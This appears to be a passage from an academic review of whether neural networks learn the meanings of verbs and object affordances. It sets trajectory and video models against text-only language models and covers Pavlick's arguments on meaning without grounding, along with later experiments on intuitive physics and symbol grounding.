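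The verb study lacks the control that gave the affordance study its most revealing result, a frozen network with random weights. Some of the 11-point gain may therefore come from features that any random network would give a linear classifier. The pretrained representation is also much larger than the raw input. A clip has 900 numbers, while 60 steps of a network 128 units wide would give the probe 7,680. The 4.1-point lead over the network trained on labels is harder to dismiss, but that network had only the small labeled set to learn from, and the results again have no error bars. Ebert and colleagues reported error margins of ±1 to ±4 points on the same dataset in 2023.

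The network handled "fall" easily but "drop" poorly, which shows a limit of the method. The two look much alike as paths through space, but dropping requires that someone was holding the object and let go. The network did poorly on "drop" even though the crowdworkers agreed well on when this happened and the network received the hand's position in every frame. Siskind had argued two decades earlier that verbs for handling objects depend more on contact and support than on the shape of the path, and "drop" fits that description.

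## Later tests and Pavlick's view of grounding

In 2023, Ebert and colleagues ran the comparison missing from the affordance study, changing the input while keeping the same kind of network. They expected 3D data to work better than 2D images for telling verbs apart, because formal accounts of verbs such as "roll" depend on 3D space, but they found no clear difference.

### One network, several inputs

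The recordings and the 24 verb labels came from the laboratory's 2022 verb study. Each network first learned to predict the next second of a recording from the preceding 1.5 seconds, and then trained further on the labels. The 3D version used the same ten numbers per frame as the verb study, including the object's rotation. The 2D trajectory version used four numbers per frame, two coordinates each for the hand and the object. For the image version, the researchers used Inception-v3, a network already trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection, to turn each frame into 2,048 numbers.

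The table gives mean average precision with 95% margins of error. The overall score pools all the verbs, so common verbs count for more.

| Input | Overall | "Fall" | "Roll" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.4 ± 1.9 | 26.8 ± 4.6 | 41.4 ± 10.5 |
| 3D trajectory | 83.4 ± 1.3 | 96.6 ± 2.6 | 60.3 ± 5.9 |
| 2D trajectory | 83.0 ± 4.0 | 95.2 ± 3.6 | 60.6 ± 7.6 |
| 2D image | 81.0 ± 2.7 | 87.7 ± 4.3 | 70.3 ± 5.2 |

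Giving every verb equal weight lowered the three trained scores to between 68 and 70 but left them just as close together. Combining images and 3D trajectories gave the highest overall score, 84.1, but the margin was not significant.

"Fall" and "roll" were the only verbs with a significant difference. The image model did worse on "fall" when the object was hidden or blended into the background. Its lead on "roll" is less certain and could be a coincidence, because with 24 verbs, about one difference should pass the usual significance test by chance.

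The 2D trajectory result for "roll" is more surprising, because that input contains no rotation yet did as well as the 3D input on a verb that is supposed to entail rotation. The labels may be partly responsible. Ebert and colleagues found that the image model's advantage often involved round objects that slid without turning, and they couldn't tell whether the crowdworkers had made mistakes or had a looser idea of rolling. A person watching a smooth ball may not see whether it turns. If the workers called such clips rolling, accurate rotation data would have lowered a network's score.

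These results weaken the 2022 claim that 3D input explains the 3D models' lead over the video model, but they don't reverse it, because the two studies differ in their training and labels. The affordance study froze its networks and used linear probes, while the 2023 networks could adjust to the labels, which may have made up for weaknesses in their pretraining. The 2023 labels also describe events rather than affordances.

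The image features had a further advantage because Inception-v3 had learned from photographs that people had sorted into named categories. When Ebert and colleagues trained an image network on the simulated frames alone, it predicted the same blurry picture for every future moment. Images therefore matched 3D data only with the help of the labeled photographs.

The scores may be similar because a network can infer 3D positions from 2D input. To test this, Ebert and colleagues trained each network to predict the object's 3D position at the end of a clip. The mean squared error was 0.410 for a random baseline, 0.084 with images, 0.041 with 2D trajectories and 0.010 with 3D trajectories. The error with 2D trajectories was about 90% lower than the baseline's. Some depth information was lost, but perhaps not the information needed to tell verbs apart.

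### Pavlick on meaning without grounding

The 2023 comparison was about which kind of contact with the world helps most. In her article of the same year, Pavlick asked the more basic question of whether a language model needs any such contact to represent meaning. She limited the question to whether these models could explain how adults understand language. Children clearly don't learn by reading the internet, so her argument leaves open whether watching balls roll helps a child learn "roll".

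Pavlick separates two demands that critics often combine under the name of grounding. One, held by Bender and Koller, is that meaning requires an intention to communicate. She counters this by citing the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who pointed out that someone might invent a private notation to solve a problem. The symbols would mean something even if the inventor never planned to show them to anyone.

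According to Harman's conceptual role semantics, a symbol gets its meaning mainly from its role in thought and inference. The meaning of "ball" would then come largely from its connections to "round", "throw" and "roll", and from the conclusions a thinker draws from them. On this view, a language model could represent meaning if its internal concepts were related to one another in the right way.

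The other demand is for a link to perception, feelings or goals. Pavlick draws one answer from conceptual role semantics, since people understand "the first baby born on 1st July 2037" without any contact with the baby. In her other answer, she accepts that words must refer to things but argues that speakers can inherit the reference from other speakers. For example, readers who have never met her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, can still use the name to refer to her because they learned it from someone who had met her. Pavlick argues that a language model could inherit reference from human text in the same way.

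Conceptual role depends on how a network organizes its concepts, which researchers can examine by studying its representations. Such studies can't confirm or refute inherited reference, because that depends on where the words came from.

### Comparing two sets of concepts

Pavlick proposes comparing a language model's concepts with those of a grounded system. The strongest result would be an isomorphism, a one-to-one mapping f that preserves every relation between concepts:

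R(a, b) in the text-trained space ⇔ R′(f(a), f(b)) in the grounded space

Here a and b are concepts, R is a relation between them, and R′ is the matching relation in the other space. If "navy" is closer to "blue" than to "pink" in one space, the same must be true in the other. Any computation on the grounded concepts could then, in principle, run on the text-trained ones with the same result. Researchers would still have to show that the two systems perform the same computations.

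Roma Patel and Pavlick had tried something similar in 2022 with words for colors and directions. They gave language models a few examples linking words to actual colors or positions and tested them on the rest. Pavlick compares this to being lost in the woods, where someone who learns which way is north and which is east can infer south and west. The examples are essential because the relations between directions don't show which direction is which. A model that had learned only where north is could swap east and west without changing those relations.

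The largest models did significantly better than chance but were far from perfect. Given examples of the primary and secondary colors and 54 shades of pink and red, a model could find the right word for a distant color such as navy. It had evidently learned something from text about how colors are arranged.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick also worked with Louis Castricato to apply the idea to whole images. Without changing the language model, which was trained only on text, they connected it to an image network with a linear projection. The projection turns the image network's numbers into weighted sums that the language model can take as input. The language model wrote fairly detailed captions when the image network had been trained on both pictures and language. When the image network had learned only to reconstruct images, the captions were cruder, and one called a tennis racket a baseball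 bat. That mistake is still informative, because people swing both at a ball.

These matches are partial and fall well short of an isomorphism. Pavlick also notes that a space learned from text should differ somewhat from a purely perceptual one, because "orange" names a fruit as well as a color.

### What an experiment could settle

Pavlick had more doubts about tests that use only text. These usually compare a language model with people, and when the model does worse, researchers can't tell whether lack of grounding is the reason. They would need two models trained on identical language, one with grounding and one without, but nobody knows the right way to provide the grounding. Her 2021 study attempted this comparison and found no measurable difference. The result would have supported her 2023 position, but she didn't use it as evidence because the language came from a narrow domain and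 she and her coauthors might have trained the grounded model badly.

Pavlick also says that she isn't taking a side in the wider dispute. She chose to defend what she saw as the minority view among researchers close to the subject, and she mainly concludes that the question remains open. The article's 96 references include neither the affordance study nor the laboratory's studies of verbs.

Her argument nonetheless suggests a similar experiment, in which researchers would compare a language model's representations of balls, cups and books with those of a network trained on motion. If a simple mapping between the two sets of representations also worked for objects not used to fit it, contact with the world would have made little difference to how these concepts are organized. If no such mapping worked, researchers could use human judgments to test which model's concepts are closer to people's.

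Experiments could also show whether a network uses the information that a probe finds. Pavlick cites studies in which researchers altered part of a model's representation and the model's later predictions changed accordingly. The affordance study instead altered the simulated physics, which changed the network's input, so it did not test whether the network used that information.

### Predicting real video

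In *Implicit Affordance Acquisition via Causal Action–Effect Modeling in the Video Domain*, Yang and Silberer (2023) applied the idea of learning from events to instructional videos, contrasting their approach with the affordance study's closed, simulated environment. They collected 4.1 million subtitled clips and trained a model to fill in either a missing verb or the missing frames that show an action's result. The model beat several text-only models on PROST, the test that supplied some of the affordance study's categories. But the training used words throughout, and in a check of 288 clips, about 70% didn't show both the action and the object.

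V-JEPA, a Meta network trained without words, is a closer parallel. It learns by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. It predicts its own representation of the missing part instead of the pixels, so it can ignore details such as the exact texture of a carpet. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested it with a method from infant psychology. They showed it pairs of videos, one of which contained a physically impossible event, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. The network passed if its prediction error, a measure of surprise, was higher for the impossible video.

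V-JEPA was right 98% of the time on one set of videos, 66% on a second and 62% on a third. Guessing would give 50% on each. The test used no probe, so a classifier couldn't have learned the answers from labels. Garrido and colleagues also compared trained networks with 20 untrained ones, a much firmer baseline than the affordance study's single No-Training score. On the second set, training raised accuracy from 58.4% to 98.1% on whether objects are properly supported and from 55.3% to 74.9% on gravity. Training didn't significantly improve accuracy on collisions or on solidity, the principle that objects can't pass through each other.

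Those gaps matter for affordances because much of the evidence about what an object can do appears when it hits something. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the network receives too few frames per second to track these collisions.

Results were very different on IntPhys2, a newer and harder set of videos with changing light, natural obstructions and sometimes a moving camera. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. Their model scored 50% on IntPhys2, exactly chance. V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.73 million hours of video, scored 52%, and people scored about 96%.

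Su and colleagues also tested a network that Garrido's group had trained on 128 hours of instructional video. It had done better than chance on the older, simpler videos, but it scored only 54% on IntPhys2. Predicting video evidently teaches a network some physical regularities, but what these 2025 models learned didn't transfer well to more realistic scenes. Su and colleagues suggest that the models may need data about the viewer's own movements and actions, which the affordance study's networks also lacked.

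### Affordances in recent models

Early language models were poor at judging affordances from text. *TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models such as ChatGPT could tell if a person could, for example, grasp or ride an object mentioned in a sentence. Accuracy stayed below 55%. Models that accept images also did poorly at first. In *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (2025), the best of 17 such models got 18% of the questions exactly right, while people got 81% to 85%.

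A newer experiment shows how much such scores can depend on the question. In *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge*, Sattigeri (2026) showed eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, pictures of 19 objects with moving parts and asked which motion a robot should apply. The models were right 16% to 47% of the time, while always answering "pull" would have scored 53%. For the eight objects whose correct answer was "push", the models chose it once in 64 attempts.

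The models had been answering about a different part of the object than the one being scored. For example, they described how to pick up a camera when the scoring concerned its button. When Sattigeri named the part in the question, accuracy rose to between 68% and 95%, and the models chose "push" in 63 of the 64 cases. So ignorance of what buttons are for wasn't the main cause of the original failures.

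The better scores don't show that the models learned this from images. The word "button" strongly suggests pushing, and a model might give that answer without using the picture. Every version of the question included the picture, so the experiment can't show whether the answer came from the word or the picture. The sample is also small, with each object accounting for about five percentage points.

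### How a model links a word to a scene

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked inside small models for the connection between words and what they refer to. They trained transformers on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes about what was happening. Every word had two unrelated codes, one for the notes and one for speech. To the model, the "book" in a scene description and the "book" that someone says were as different as "book" and "horse", so it had to learn that they go together.

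They measured this learning with surprisal, −log P(word), which is high when the model considers a word unlikely:

gain = surprisal of "book" after a scene with another object − surprisal of "book" after a scene with a book

The gain grew during training, and how often the two codes appeared near each other explained less and less of it. Wu and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads in the middle layers, which carry information from the scene to the point where the model predicts the spoken word. When they switched these heads off, average surprisal rose from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of random heads left it at 4.76. If surprisal is measured with the natural logarithm, as is usual, this rise means the model gave the correct word a little less than half its former probability.

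This is the kind of causal evidence Pavlick asked for, and a probe alone can't provide it. In the main experiment, however, the "scene" was a written description, so the model was linking one set of symbols to another. Wu and colleagues found similar heads in a model trained on dialogues about photographs, with image features from a network that had never trained on text. Both models received words and scenes together, and Bender and Koller had allowed that this might be enough to learn some meaning. The experiments show how a model can link words to scenes when its data connect them, but not whether text alone is enough to learn meaning.

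### Evidence that text is not enough

The strongest recent evidence against relying on text comes from human ratings of words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. Some ratings covered qualities such as how exciting a word is. Others covered how much a person experiences something through the senses, such as a flower by smelling it, or through movement, such as actions of the torso.

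For each model and type of rating, Xu and colleagues checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for general ratings, but only 4 of 24 for sensory ratings and 2 of 20 for movement ratings. Those six sensory and movement results all came from GPT-4, which had trained on images as well as text, rather than from the two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM.

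The pattern fits the idea that text conveys bodily experience poorly, but it doesn't establish the cause. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its access to images, and Gemini, which was also trained on images, didn't succeed on any of the sensory or motor ratings. All four models are now old. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later finding that training a model on some of the human ratings substantially improves its other ratings, so it raises the possibility that such training reorganizes what the model already represents. Rating how much a flower involves the torso is also quite different from knowing that a flower can be picked.

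Newer models still respond to abstract words differently from people. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, what came to mind for words such as "justice". People mentioned feelings and inner states more often than the models, which relied more on word associations. The correlation between models and people never exceeded 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people. When the researchers instead asked for ratings of how strongly words relate to emotion, color and other qualities, the best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people. Like Sattigeri's result, this supports Pavlick's warning against inferring what a model represents from one kind of behavior.

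Some critics would not accept good ratings as evidence of meaning. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who formulated the symbol grounding problem in 1990, accepts that people learn many words from other words. But in *Language writ large* (2025), he argues that this works only if the learner has already connected some words directly to things through the senses and action. Pavlick's readers can learn who Jean Pavlick is because they already know what a grandmother is. A language model has no words connected to things in this way, so the dispute is over whether all its links to the world can be indirect.

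In *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?*, Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025) extend the objection to models trained on images and video. They argue that a learner needs to act, observe the consequences and build abstract concepts on simpler ones, as children do. By that standard, the affordance study's networks would also fall short, because they learned from observation without acting.

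The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the opposite position in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They hold that an internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training selected the state because the information was useful. The information can arrive indirectly, through text people wrote about the world. In their view, neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for this.

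By Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, the No-Training model, the affordance study's random baseline, didn't represent rolling. A probe could detect rolling objects from its representations, but no training had selected the states that carried this information. The 3D Blind model could meet this standard, but only if training had shaped its corresponding states because they helped it predict motion. That can't be determined from its probe score for rolling, which was nearly identical to the No-Training model's.
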